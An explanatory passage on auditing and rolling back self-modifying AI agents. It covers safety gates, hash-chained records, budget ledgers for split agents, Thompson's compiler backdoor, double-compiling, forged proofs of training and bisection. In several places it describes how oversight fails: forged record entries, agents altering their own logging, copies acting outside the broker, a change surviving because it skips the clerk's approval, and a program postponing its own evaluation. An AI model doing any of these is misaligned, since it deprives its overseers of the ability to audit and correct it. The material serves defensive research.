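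Duan and colleagues used nine language models as judges and measured how often they gave a randomly chosen harmful update a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. With a comparison, the average rose from 76% to 94% in the grid worlds, and from 68% to 83% for written memories of customer-service agents. The strongest judge gained almost nothing in the grid worlds, where it already reached 99.4% without a comparison.

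In a longer experiment, 464 programs each went through ten rounds of self-modification. An acceptance counts as harmful if it lowers a hidden safety score, and a sequence counts as degraded if any accepted version scores below the starting program. The table includes a rival method with four separate critics, each given only the candidate.

| Gate | Sequences with a harmful acceptance | Degraded at any point | Degraded at the end |
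|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and number of steps | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Four critics | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

DoppelVet reduced the number of degraded sequences from 141 to 2 while still accepting about 90% of the safe updates.

The grid worlds are small enough for a program to try every update, so a suitable alternative is easy to find. The results for customer service were much weaker. Agents using memories that DoppelVet chose broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 for the original gate. In 24 cases, one of the two memories led to a violation and the other didn't, and DoppelVet picked the safer one 16 times. Choosing at random would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

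Duan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one update to another doesn't guarantee that either is safe. If both notes had the payment agent leave out the supplier's name, the comparison might not reveal this. The decision also depends on a language model's judgment, so it comes with no error probability that an owner could count toward an error budget.

### Replaying earlier cases

A fix for one failure can break something that used to work. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* tests for this by replaying earlier sessions with the agent's proposed rule applied. Each round uses up to three failed sessions and up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions where at least one measurement was originally good. The rule passes if it improves the relevant measurement by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measurement drops by 0.05 or more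 in any session.

Across 16 combinations of language models and task sets, the replay test accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted these too, so a third of its 631 accepted rules would have caused damage that replay detected.

The true share is probably higher, because two protected cases cover very little. If a rule breaks 10% of what the agent used to do well, two randomly chosen cases would reveal this only 19% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 29 cases. The harness doesn't choose protected cases for their relevance to the new rule, although the paper suggests this as an improvement.

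The paper lists other limitations. The measurements cover only task performance, so a rule that makes the agent faster but less careful with customers' data could pass. Replay also can't show the effects of irreversible actions. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and the paper doesn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. A change of 0.05 in a handful of sessions could easily be due to chance, so these acceptances have no known error rate, unlike SGM's.

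When replay isn't possible, the harness checks only whether the failure recurs in the next three sessions, and doesn't check any protected cases. It validated every rule in one set of command-line tasks this way, because replay would have meant rebuilding the whole environment each time. It rejected none of those rules, possibly because the test is too lenient.

Agents with the harness completed more of their work on average in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The comparison agents couldn't add rules at all, so the experiment didn't measure how much the gate contributed. Measuring that would require a third group that kept every rule it proposed. The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

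Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. With one language model, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70 and the agent's advantage turned into a small disadvantage. The harness has a second check that replays all stored cases under all current rules, but it flags only drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases. It could miss a smaller loss spread over many tasks, most of which were not stored.

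## Whether the record is complete and true

Any argument from the record to the current version assumes that the record contains every change, that nobody has altered its entries, and that the agent now running is the version the record leads to. If somebody once edited the payment agent's limiter by hand and left no entry, the auditor may hold 300 valid proofs about a different agent from the one now paying the invoices.

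### Hash chains

A hash chain makes it possible to detect altered entries. Let H be a hash function. The record-keeper first computes the hash of v_0, and then computes the hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

h_0 = H(v_0)

h_k = H(h_(k−1), entry k)

For the payment agent's first three changes, again with very short hashes, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
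|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v_0 | none | 5b1e |
| 1 | Waiting time: 30 → 60 seconds | 5b1e | 90c4 |
| 2 | New note: "Invoices from Marlow Ltd are routine. Keep the approval request short." | 90c4 | e27a |
| 3 | Further training of the invoice reader on 2,000 old invoices | e27a | 47d3 |

An auditor checks the chain by recomputing every hash, starting with the first entry. Suppose a forger deletes the second sentence of the note from entry 2. The hash of the shortened entry is 1f88, which doesn't match the stored e27a. The forger can replace e27a with 1f88, but entry 3 still lists e27a as the previous hash. If the forger changes that too, the hash of entry 3 changes, say to b605.

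Nothing follows entry 3, so the forged chain is consistent, and the auditor can't detect the forgery from the record alone. An auditor who wrote down 47d3 last week will notice that the chain now ends in b605. A hash kept out of the forger's reach therefore protects every entry up to that point, but none after it. If the owner emails the latest hash to the auditor each evening, a forger can still rewrite or delete entries made since the last email. Signatures don't help if the agent can use the signing key, because the agent can then sign the forged chain too.

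A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the invoice reader actually trained on 2,200 invoices, including the 200 test invoices, entry 3 was false from the start, and the chain protects it just as well as it would a true entry.

An auditor can catch some false entries by checking whether the entries in a record make sense together. The preprint *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* tested this with 28 forged records, changing an important fact in each, such as a budget or an ancestor, and recomputing the surrounding hashes. A separate checker rejected all 28 because the facts broke the system's rules, for example by spending more than the budget allowed. But a false entry that breaks no rule would pass. The prototype doesn't evaluate the evidence for each approval and stores only a hash of it, so it couldn't tell whether the invoice reader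 read 192 of 200 invoices correctly.

### Finding changes that nobody recorded

To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the record with something outside it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), a preprint from a company that makes its own agent runtime, describes one such comparison. Before a run, the runtime saves the state of a fixed set of objects, such as files. Afterwards, it compares the observed changes with the actions that the log lists as approved and executed. The run passes if both contain the same operations on the same targets, each the same number of times.

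This test detects changes without entries, entries without changes, and approved actions that silently failed or hit the wrong target. In 27,000 simulated runs, it detected every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. That isn't surprising, because the faults were of exactly these four kinds.

The comparison ignores content, as Metere acknowledges. If the owner approves one note and the agent writes a different note to the same file, the run passes. Storing a hash of the approved text would solve this. The test also misses data the agent reads and leaks, and it can mistake someone else's edit to a file for the agent's. If D comes only from comparing the first state with the last, the test misses any change the agent makes and undoes in between, such as raising a spending cap from 100 to 500 and then lowering it back to 100.

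The comparison covers only the objects that the runtime was monitoring. A log of code changes has the same weakness, because an agent can also change its later behaviour in many places outside the code.

| Place | Change that a code log misses | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the running program | The agent replaces a function while it runs, and the file stays the same | Restart the agent from its files |
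| Notes and databases | The agent saves a note like the one from d_2 in a database outside version control | Include the database in the record |
| Other files | A software update replaces a library, or the agent leaves a script in a temporary folder | Record the whole disk, or start with a fresh one |
| Outside services | The agent sets up a standing order, or a provider changes the language model behind a name | Get the service's own log, and record exact model versions |
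| Copies | The agent starts a copy on another server, and the copy changes itself | Keep passwords where a copy can't use them |

It is easy to overlook one of these. The prototype in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* identifies a version by eight items, including its code, the language model it uses and its policy for memory. The contents of memory aren't among the eight, so the note from d_2 might not count as a change. Anyone who deploys the system has to add such items, and the preprint's claims don't cover any they leave out.

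Metere proposes freezing skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, during a session. If the agent tries to edit one, the runtime asks a person to approve the change and logs the hashes before and after, even if the person refuses. This works only if the agent can't edit the log. Some agents have altered their own logging, so the logging software belongs in the protected layer.

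### When an agent splits in two

Copies of an agent can together exceed a limit even if each copy's record is complete and true. In an example from *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an agent is allowed to spend 100 in total and creates two successors. Each successor passes the same check as a single replacement would, and each receives the agent's permission to spend 100, so together they can spend 200. An auditor who follows either lineage back to v_0 finds nothing wrong, because neither contains more than 100 of spending.

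Permissions, like money, can cause problems. If one successor is allowed to read confidential data and the other to message outsiders, together they can leak the data, even though nobody authorised that combination.

The preprint proposes a ledger that the agents can't modify. A component called the broker checks the ledger before every protected action, such as a payment. When an agent splits, the ledger does the following:

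1. It calculates how much of the agent's budget remains.
2. It checks that each successor has an independent approval and that the successors' budgets add up to no more than the remainder.
3. In a single step, it retires the old agent and activates the successors.

Let B be the original budget, c the total that all versions have spent so far, and b_1, …, b_m the remaining budgets of the active versions. The ledger maintains

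c + b_1 + … + b_m ≤ B.

If the agent has spent 25 of its budget of 100, its two successors could receive 40 and 35, since 25 + 40 + 35 = 100. When the first successor spends 10, the total spent, c, rises to 35 and that successor's remaining budget, b_1, falls to 30, so the sum is still 100. In the prototype, two active versions also can't hold the same permission, so one successor might pay domestic suppliers and the other foreign ones.

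Going back to an old version doesn't restore its budget. In one test, the first version, v_0, had used 90 of its budget of 100, and its successor could use only the remaining 10. If the owner restores v_0's code, the ledger records the restored code as a new version with a new identity and whatever budget is left.

The preprint proves that seven invariants hold after every step:

- **I1:** Each version's identity is tied to its contents and its one parent.
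- **I2:** Each active version had independent approval, or a grant from outside if it is the first of its line.
- **I3:** Each active version's record lists all its ancestors, and nobody has revoked any of them.
- **I4:** No authorisation, identifier or deduction counts twice.
- **I5:** Spending and remaining budgets stay within the original grant, and the remaining budgets also stay within a permanent ceiling for the whole population.
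- **I6:** Each protected action belongs to exactly one version, which was active at the time and had the permission and the budget.
- **I7:** A retired version or revoked ancestor never becomes active again.

The proof relies on ten assumptions:

- **A1:** Every protected action goes through the broker.
- **A2:** Identities and records are authentic, and the agent can't forge them.
- **A3:** Nobody can rewrite the history or reactivate a retired version.
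- **A4:** The ledger knows every version's one parent before the version becomes active.
- **A5:** The descriptions of actions and the rules for combining permissions omit nothing relevant.
- **A6:** The ledger carries out each change completely or not at all.
- **A7:** Approvals that count as independent come from people or systems the agent doesn't control.
- **A8:** Each transfer names the exact versions involved and hands over no more than the old version had left.
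- **A9:** The ledger checks for revoked ancestors at every protected action and every change of version.
- **A10:** Repeating a request for a protected action doesn't carry it out or charge for it twice.

A8 comes close to assuming the conclusion, so most of the difficulty is in building a system that meets these conditions. A1 and A4 restate the completeness assumption. The broker rejects payments from an unregistered copy, but the copy can still do anything that doesn't go through the broker.

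The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 of the preprint's own test cases. A simpler rule that checks each version against its own limit got 29 right, and the split was one of the three it missed. In tests that interrupted a handover at 16 different points, the ledger always recovered to the state before or after the handover, never to one with two active versions. The preprint also tests the ledger with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but only for one scripted edit and a restart, not a full run of self-improvement. The prototype doesn't verify who is sending it commands, so A2 remains an assumption.

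### Rebuilding the current version

The auditor also needs to know that the running agent is the one in the record. Replay determines what v_n should be, and the auditor can compare the hash of that version with the hash of the files on the agent's server. Even if the hashes match, the program in memory may differ from the files, or the agent may have altered the tool that computes the hashes.

A safer procedure is to have the protected layer start the agent. Each night, it could rebuild v_n from the record on an empty machine, check the hash and launch the result. This would erase unrecorded changes to memory and files, so the owner wouldn't have to find them. But it wouldn't remove standing orders at the bank or copies on other servers.

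Rebuilding often fails for ordinary reasons. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler reports that many organisations can't regenerate their own programs exactly because their records omit something the build needs.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a hidden flaw, because the tools that rebuild the agent also have a history. The most important tool is usually the compiler, which translates human-readable source code into a binary, the instructions the computer runs.

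### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in three stages how a compiler could pass on malicious code that appears nowhere in its source.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra text and reproduce that too.

The second stage shows how a binary can contain information that its source lacks. The C compiler is itself written in C. Suppose a programmer wants it to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The natural line to add to the compiler's source is "if the input is `\v`, output `\v`", but the existing compiler rejects it because it doesn't yet support the symbol. The programmer writes "output 11" instead and compiles that. The new binary supports `\v`, so the programmer can now replace 11 with `\v` in the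 source and compile it again. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later binary inherits it from the one before.

The third stage uses the same method for an attack:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program. When it compiles that program, it inserts a back door that accepts a password of his choice.
2. He adds code that recognises the source of the compiler itself. When it compiles that, it inserts both pieces of malicious code into the new binary, using the self-printing method from the first stage.
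3. He compiles this source and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He removes both pieces from the source.

The source is now clean. But whenever someone compiles it with the installed binary, the new compiler contains both pieces again, and every login program it compiles has the back door.

A complete record of the source would include the edits that added and removed the malicious code. But Thompson could have made those edits on a private copy and installed only the resulting binary. That unrecorded change would persist no matter how many recorded changes followed. An auditor who used the installed binary to rebuild the compiler from its clean source would get an identical binary and conclude that nothing was wrong.

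The payment agent would be just as vulnerable. A malicious compiler could recognise the limiter's source and leave out the test against the cap. The proofs about the source would still be valid, but the binary would pay any amount. Necula's method avoids this problem because it checks the machine code itself.

Thompson carried out the attack inside Bell Labs, but accounts differ on whether anyone detected it. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody did. In a page of personal notes titled *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi says that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are weak evidence, but the method they describe suits the attack, since comparing successive binaries is one of the few checks that don't depend on the source.

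### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler worked out how to detect such an attack with a second compiler, an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let A be the binary in question, s its supposed source, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. The basic test has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile s with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

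X and A will usually be different binaries, because T and A's original compiler translate the same source differently. But if both translations are correct, X and A both do what s specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same input. If A came from compiling s with an honest copy of itself, then compiling s with X must also produce A, so Y equals A.

Y doesn't contain Thompson's code, because neither s nor T does, so the comparison fails if A contains it. When the compiler was built with an older compiler that has a different source, step 1 uses the older compiler's source instead.

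The test works only if T interprets the source in the way the source requires, the compiler that s describes always produces the same output from the same input, and T contains no malicious code that affects the test. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code that doesn't affect the test.

The owner could avoid the double compilation by using T for everything, but T may be unsuitable for daily work, and an attacker would then only have to corrupt T. To defeat the test, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The owner can make this harder by repeating the test with other compilers.

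Experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that independently written programs often share mistakes. Wheeler accepts that two compilers might well share an ordinary bug, but argues that they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-reproducing malicious code by accident.

Wheeler proved the method correct using a theorem prover and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

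The method doesn't carry over directly to an agent's own changes. A compiler's source determines its output, but the instruction "improve this prompt" doesn't, so two honest language models will usually write different prompts. This doesn't matter much for code and text, because the record contains the edit itself, which an auditor can read. Weights are harder to audit. Suppose v_3 labels 5,000 invoices and v_4's invoice reader trains on those labels. The new reader can inherit v_3's mistakes even though the training code is clean, much as the C compiler inherited the number 11. An auditor would have to look for those mistakes in the stored labels.

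### Building from a few hundred bytes

To address the same problem, the bootstrappable-builds project tries to start with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, then build everything else from source.

A Linux system normally starts from a set of ready-made binaries, including a compiler. According to GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, these binaries total about 250 MB and are "next to impossible" to inspect. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the distribution replaced them with hex0, a 357-byte binary. This program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, so anyone who can look up the processor's instructions can verify the 714 digits that make up the program itself.

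From hex0, the build proceeds in small steps:

1. hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which includes a larger C compiler.
3. Mes builds TinyCC, a small but practical C compiler.
4. TinyCC and other tools lead to a version of GCC from around 2001, and that leads to newer versions.

This is another argument by induction. If hex0 is correct, and each stage's source is free of bugs and malicious code, then each stage correctly builds the next. Unlike double-compiling, this method needs no second compiler, but someone has to read the source of every stage.

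The chain still depends on other binaries. According to the GNU Mes manual, a prebuilt program of about 25 MiB runs the build steps and could in principle swap one file for another. The operating system and the processor could interfere too. Thompson warned that malicious code gets harder to detect at lower levels, and is hardest to detect in a processor's microcode. Guix offers the full chain for two types of processor, 32-bit and 64-bit x86.

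### Replaying training

An auditor can rebuild v_3 of the payment agent by copying the stored weights, but this doesn't show that training on the 2,000 listed invoices produced them. To check that, the auditor has to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the stored ones.

Rounding makes an exact match difficult. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. On parallel hardware, the order of addition can vary between runs, and the resulting differences can grow over millions of training steps.

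The auditor also has to use the same random numbers, software versions and type of processor. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a single-author preprint, reviews engineers' progress on this. With careful settings, the training software PyTorch can repeat a run on the same machine and software version, but it doesn't guarantee identical results on different hardware. In 2022, researchers reproduced seven models exactly by recording the random numbers and replacing the operations that caused variation.

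Running a language model has similar problems. The preprint cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most of the variation to servers that process requests in batches, because the batch size affects how the processor splits its sums. With new routines that avoid this, a model gave bit-identical answers in 1,000 runs, though throughput fell by about 61%. Another team reduced the slowdown to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from its own scored outputs.

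For a small invoice reader, exact replay may therefore be practical. For the largest models, the main obstacle is the cost of training twice.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to convince an auditor without a full rerun. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof of learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. The auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats their training, and accepts the proof if each result is close enough to the saved weights. The auditor has to allow a small difference because of rounding.

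A trainer can exploit that allowance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* showed that batches from one dataset can reproduce training steps from another to within a small error. If the invoice reader trained on the test invoices, the trainer could search the permitted invoices for batches with nearly the same effect and list those instead. If the error is within the allowance, the auditor will accept the proof, no matter how many intervals they repeat.

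*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes ways to produce a false training history that passes the check, using a fraction of the computation that real training takes. It also argues that nobody can prove a proof-of-learning scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works.

The owner can make forgery harder. Before training begins, the trainer could give the auditor a hash of the dataset, and the auditor could then choose the random number that determines the order of the invoices, so the trainer couldn't pick convenient batches afterwards. If the training is also exactly repeatable, the auditor can insist on identical weights.

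Cryptographic proofs don't need the allowance, since they can show that every step followed exactly from the data and the earlier weights, even if the data stay secret. But producing one takes far more computing than the training. None of these proofs shows that the dataset matches its label. If someone has retyped the test invoices and filed them as old ones, a perfect proof will still confirm that the reader trained on the dataset labeled "old invoices".

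### Reproducible builds of self-improving systems

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* combines many of these ideas into seven requirements for AI systems that improve themselves:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| R1 | A complete list of inputs, including the exact training data, starting weights, settings, software and hardware |
| R2 | Training that gives identical results, or else a stated tolerance and a statistical test |
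| R3 | Disclosure of the required hardware, or software that removes the differences between machines |
| R4 | Independent organisations that repeat the training or run the model, and publish hashes of the results |
| R5 | A signed log of every self-modification |
| R6 | Self-modifications that keep the system reproducible |
| R7 | Costs low enough for people to comply |

The preprint doesn't test these proposals on a system. R2's tolerance would allow someone to substitute training data, so an auditor who needs to know which data a model was never trained on should require identical results.

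R7 allows outsiders to rebuild only a sample of the changes, which saves money but can easily miss a single false entry. If they rebuild 30 randomly chosen changes out of the payment agent's 300, they have a 10% chance of including the false one. Sampling is better at catching widespread errors. If 30 of the 300 entries were false, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include at least one.

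R6, the most ambitious requirement, applies when the agent rewrites its training code. The new code must also give reproducible results, and so must any code that later versions write. The preprint describes this as a research target that no existing design is known to meet. An auditor reviewing a finished record only needs each recorded build to be reproducible. For a small agent, the gate could check this by building each new version on two separate machines and rejecting it if the results differ.

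## Tracing behaviour to a past change and undoing it

Suppose the payment agent's record is complete and true, and the clerk notices that approval requests from v_80 no longer give the supplier's account number. Requests from v_0 always did. The owner wants to know which of the 80 changes caused this, and whether undoing it will repair the agent.

### Bisection

Testing a few versions is usually faster for the owner than reading all 80 changes. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes the standard method, bisection, which programmers often run with the tool git bisect. It needs a good version, a bad version, and a test that tells them apart. The owner tests the version halfway between the two. If that version is good, the fault came later, and if it is bad, the fault came with that version or an earlier one. Either result rules out half of the changes.

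Suppose the fault came from d_54, a new note that says "Leave out anything the clerk can look up". The search then runs as follows:

| Test | Version | Account number in the request? | Changes still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v_40 | Yes | d_41 to d_80 |
| 2 | v_60 | No | d_41 to d_60 |
| 3 | v_50 | Yes | d_51 to d_60 |
| 4 | v_55 | No | d_51 to d_55 |
| 5 | v_52 | Yes | d_53 to d_55 |
| 6 | v_53 | Yes | d_54 and d_55 |
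| 7 | v_54 | No | d_54 |

Seven tests are always enough to find the responsible change among 80, because each test halves the number of candidates, and seven tests can therefore handle up to 2^7 = 128. A thousand changes take at most ten tests. The owner has to be able to rebuild each tested version from the record, but doesn't have to know what kind of edit to look for.

When each test takes a lot of time or computation, it can help to start with the changes most likely to have caused the fault. *BISCEPTER* reports that in large systems such as compilers, operating-system kernels and databases, half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of the history. It therefore picks the version to test by splitting the estimated probability in half, instead of the number of changes. Faults in an agent's modification history may not cluster in recent changes in the same way.

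### When bisection misleads

Bisection assumes that a fault persists once a change has introduced it. Suppose instead that d_20 removed the account number, d_45 brought it back, and d_70 removed it again. The owner finds that v_40 is bad, searches the first 40 changes, and ends at d_20. That change did introduce the fault, because bisection with reliable tests always ends at a good version followed directly by a bad one. But undoing d_20 won't repair v_80, because d_70 is still in place.

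In the experiments of *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems* (2017), ordinary binary search found the most recent change from good to bad in only 29% of cases. A search that works backwards from the faulty version in growing steps found it in 86%.

Two changes can also cause a fault together, like the higher spending cap and the extra invoices. If d_30 raises the cap and d_60 adds the invoices, the agent can first break the spending rule at v_60, so bisection identifies only d_60. To find the other change, the owner can apply d_60 to earlier versions and bisect again. With d_60 added, v_0 still obeys the rule and v_59 doesn't, so six more tests lead to d_30. This works only if d_60 can be applied to those older versions, which may not contain the code it edits.

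Unreliable tests are a more frequent problem. Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) points out that a new failure of such a test may have nothing to do with the latest change. Agents built on language models usually behave this way. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, a preprint from the company Uniphore, Wang and Qi (2026) compared two sets of runs of an unchanged agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The outcome differed on 8% of the tasks.

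If each test of the payment agent gives the wrong verdict 8% of the time, the probability that all seven verdicts are right is only 0.92^7, or 56%. Running each test five times and using the majority verdict raises this to about 97%, but requires 35 runs. A precaution that requires fewer runs is to retest only the last good version and the first bad one, many times each, after the search ends. If v_40 wrongly appeared bad, every later test would find a good version and the search would end at d_40. Retesting v_40 would then reveal the mistake.

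Rare faults take more requests to detect. If v_54 leaves out the account number in only 5% of its requests, the owner has to look at 59 requests per version for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### Branching a run

Bisection identifies a change, but the owner may also want to know what that change did in use. ActiveGraph, the runtime whose event log makes exact replay possible, can resume a run from a chosen event under different settings, which Nakajima calls a fork. The new branch copies the log up to that event and rebuilds the agent's state from the stored responses, so a fork at step 150 of a 200-step run makes no new model calls for the first 149 steps. The runtime can then list every object, link and edit that differs between the two runs.

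The payment agent's owner could fork the run just before d_54 and leave that change out. If the owner then applies d_55 to d_80 as recorded, comparing the branch with the original run shows the effect of d_54 alone. If the agent instead chooses its own later changes, the comparison also includes any influence d_54 had on them. In both cases the branch should use a test bank, because its payments would otherwise be real.

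Model calls after the fork are live too, so two branches would differ somewhat even with identical settings. The owner therefore needs several branches with d_54 and several without, and should first measure how much identical branches differ. Wang and Qi made this kind of comparison for three prompt changes that an automatic gate had accepted. The changes altered the outcome of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when nothing was changed. About as many tasks went from failure to success as the other way, so the average pass rate hardly moved and would not have revealed these effects.

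Nakajima suggests that a self-improving agent could try each proposed change in a fork before adopting it. This is a plausible use of the design, but the paper doesn't present or measure such an agent.

### The success-story algorithm

An agent can also use its own history to decide which changes to undo. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an early method for doing this in a program that earns rewards and modifies itself.

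Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. Before each edit, the program saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it always removes the latest entry first. The stack also holds tags, each with a time and the total reward at that time. At a checkpoint at time t, the algorithm does the following:

1. If the stack contains no tag, it adds the tag (t, R(t)) and stops.
2. Otherwise it takes the latest tag, (t′, R(t′)), and the one before it, (t″, R(t″)). If there is no earlier tag, it uses time 0 and reward 0.
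3. If (R(t) − R(t′))/(t − t′) is greater than (R(t) − R(t″))/(t − t″), it keeps all the edits, adds the tag (t, R(t)) and stops.
4. Otherwise it restores the values saved since t′, removes that tag, and returns to step 1.

So a change survives only while the reward per unit of time since that change is higher than the rate since the previous surviving change. If the tags that survive a checkpoint have times t_1 to t_m, then

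R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t_1))/(t − t_1) < … < (R(t) − R(t_m))/(t − t_m).

The algorithm compares only the latest two tags at a time. This is enough because earlier checkpoints have already put the older ones in order.

Suppose a program made one change at time 40, when its total reward was 10, and another at time 80, when the total was 40. At time 100 the total is 50.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
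|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 40, so the algorithm undoes the later change. It then keeps the earlier change because the rate since time 40 (0.67) is higher than the rate since the start (0.50).

A bad change can cause a good one to be undone if the next checkpoint comes late. Suppose the program had earned nothing after time 80, and the next checkpoint came at time 160. The algorithm would undo the change from time 80 because the reward rate since then is 0. The rate since time 40 would be 30/120 = 0.25, the same as the overall rate of 40/160, so the algorithm would also undo the change from time 40, even though the program had earned 0.75 per unit of time between the two changes. The algorithm deliberately judges each change by all the later successes and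 failures, because an early change may prepare the way for later ones.

In one experiment, a program searched for instructions that would take a simulated agent to increasingly distant goals in a maze. After each success, it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. After the fifth goal, the probabilities were too specific to that goal and slowed the search for the sixth, until the algorithm undid some of the edits. When the program carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, it needed 873,000 steps in total with the algorithm and 1.82 million without. At the end, 63 edits remained with the algorithm and 996 without it.

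### Why survival is not evidence of safety

A change that survives has scored well on whatever the reward measures. Suppose the payment agent earns a point for each invoice it pays, and a change lets it pay small invoices without asking the clerk. The agent no longer waits for approval, so it pays more invoices per hour, and the change survives because it breaks the approval rule.

Even the evidence of benefit is limited. The program runs only once, so the algorithm has a single observation of what followed each change. If suppliers switch to cleaner invoices at time 80, whatever the agent changed at time 80 will look beneficial. In another experiment by Schmidhuber and colleagues, the program could also postpone its own next checkpoint, so a harmful change might delay the evaluation that would remove it.

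Schmidhuber later drew a similar contrast in *Gödel Machines*, noting that the success-story algorithm measures usefulness empirically and doesn't necessarily encourage provably optimal changes. An auditor would also need a separate log, because the algorithm deletes a change from the stack when undoing it.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

The success-story algorithm undoes the latest change first, so using it to remove d_54 from v_80 would also undo the 26 changes that followed. Removing d_54 alone requires an undo procedure that still works after other parts of the agent have changed.

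EvoUndo tests whether language models can write such procedures. Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks, each requiring a change to a simulated harness. Along with the change, the model had to write one program that records the old values beforehand and another that restores them. The test applies the change, runs the restoring program, and compares the result with the original state. It repeats this from many starting states, because an undo that always sets a waiting time to 30 seconds is wrong if the original value was 20.

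Of the 600 changes, 478 improved the harness as intended, but 197 of those (41.2%) failed the undo test. All 96 improvements to configuration values passed, while 75 of the 76 improvements to middleware failed. Middleware here is an ordered list of filters that requests pass through. An undo therefore has to restore the order as well as the contents, but the language for writing undo programs had no operation for restoring order.

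Sah and colleagues then let the model revise its undo programs up to four times, without altering the change itself. In the original language, it repaired none of the 197 failures. When they added operations to the language for ordered lists, event listeners, files and network connections, it repaired 180, bringing the number of reversible improvements to 461 of 478. An automatic procedure with full access to the old states showed that 48 of the failures could be repaired even in the original language. The model repaired 38 of these when given a list of the values that were still wrong.

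An undo that works from a couple of starting states may still fail from others. On 300 new tasks, 179 undo programs passed a test with two starting states, but 30 of them failed a broader test with 100. When the first test used 20 states, all 105 programs that passed it also passed the broader test, but it rejected 47 programs that would have passed the broader test.

A much simpler method did better. In another experiment, Sah and colleagues made a change, then a legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first.

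| Method | Later change in a different part of the harness | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the earlier change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness always fails because it also removes the later change. Saving and restoring only the affected values succeeded in every case where EvoUndo did, and in others too. Both selective methods had trouble when the two changes affected the same part. For example, if d_10 adds a filter to a list and d_12 adds another, restoring the list from before d_10 removes both.

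Wang and Qi also found that saving the old version works better than reconstructing it. After they restored a saved prompt, the agent's outcomes matched its earlier ones on 95% of tasks, the same rate as between two sets of runs of an unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements. With these, outcomes matched on only 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent on the same tasks. Wang and Qi tested only prompts, but the result is a good reason to keep old weights too. They recommend letting a change take effect without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured how well its evaluator agrees with a trusted one.

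Restoring the old values exactly doesn't guarantee that the agent will work. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is still valid given what has happened since. Suppose d_54 had also changed the format of the agent's notes, and d_60 had added code that reads the new format. Undoing only d_54 would then break that code.

Removing d_54 from v_80 therefore creates a new, untested version, v_81. The removal has to pass the gate like any other change. The certificates for d_55 to d_80 may not carry over, because they refer to versions that included d_54. Going back to v_53 avoids this problem, since its certificates still apply, but the owner loses the later improvements. The limiter's running total must also carry over, as with any other change.

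### Effects outside the agent

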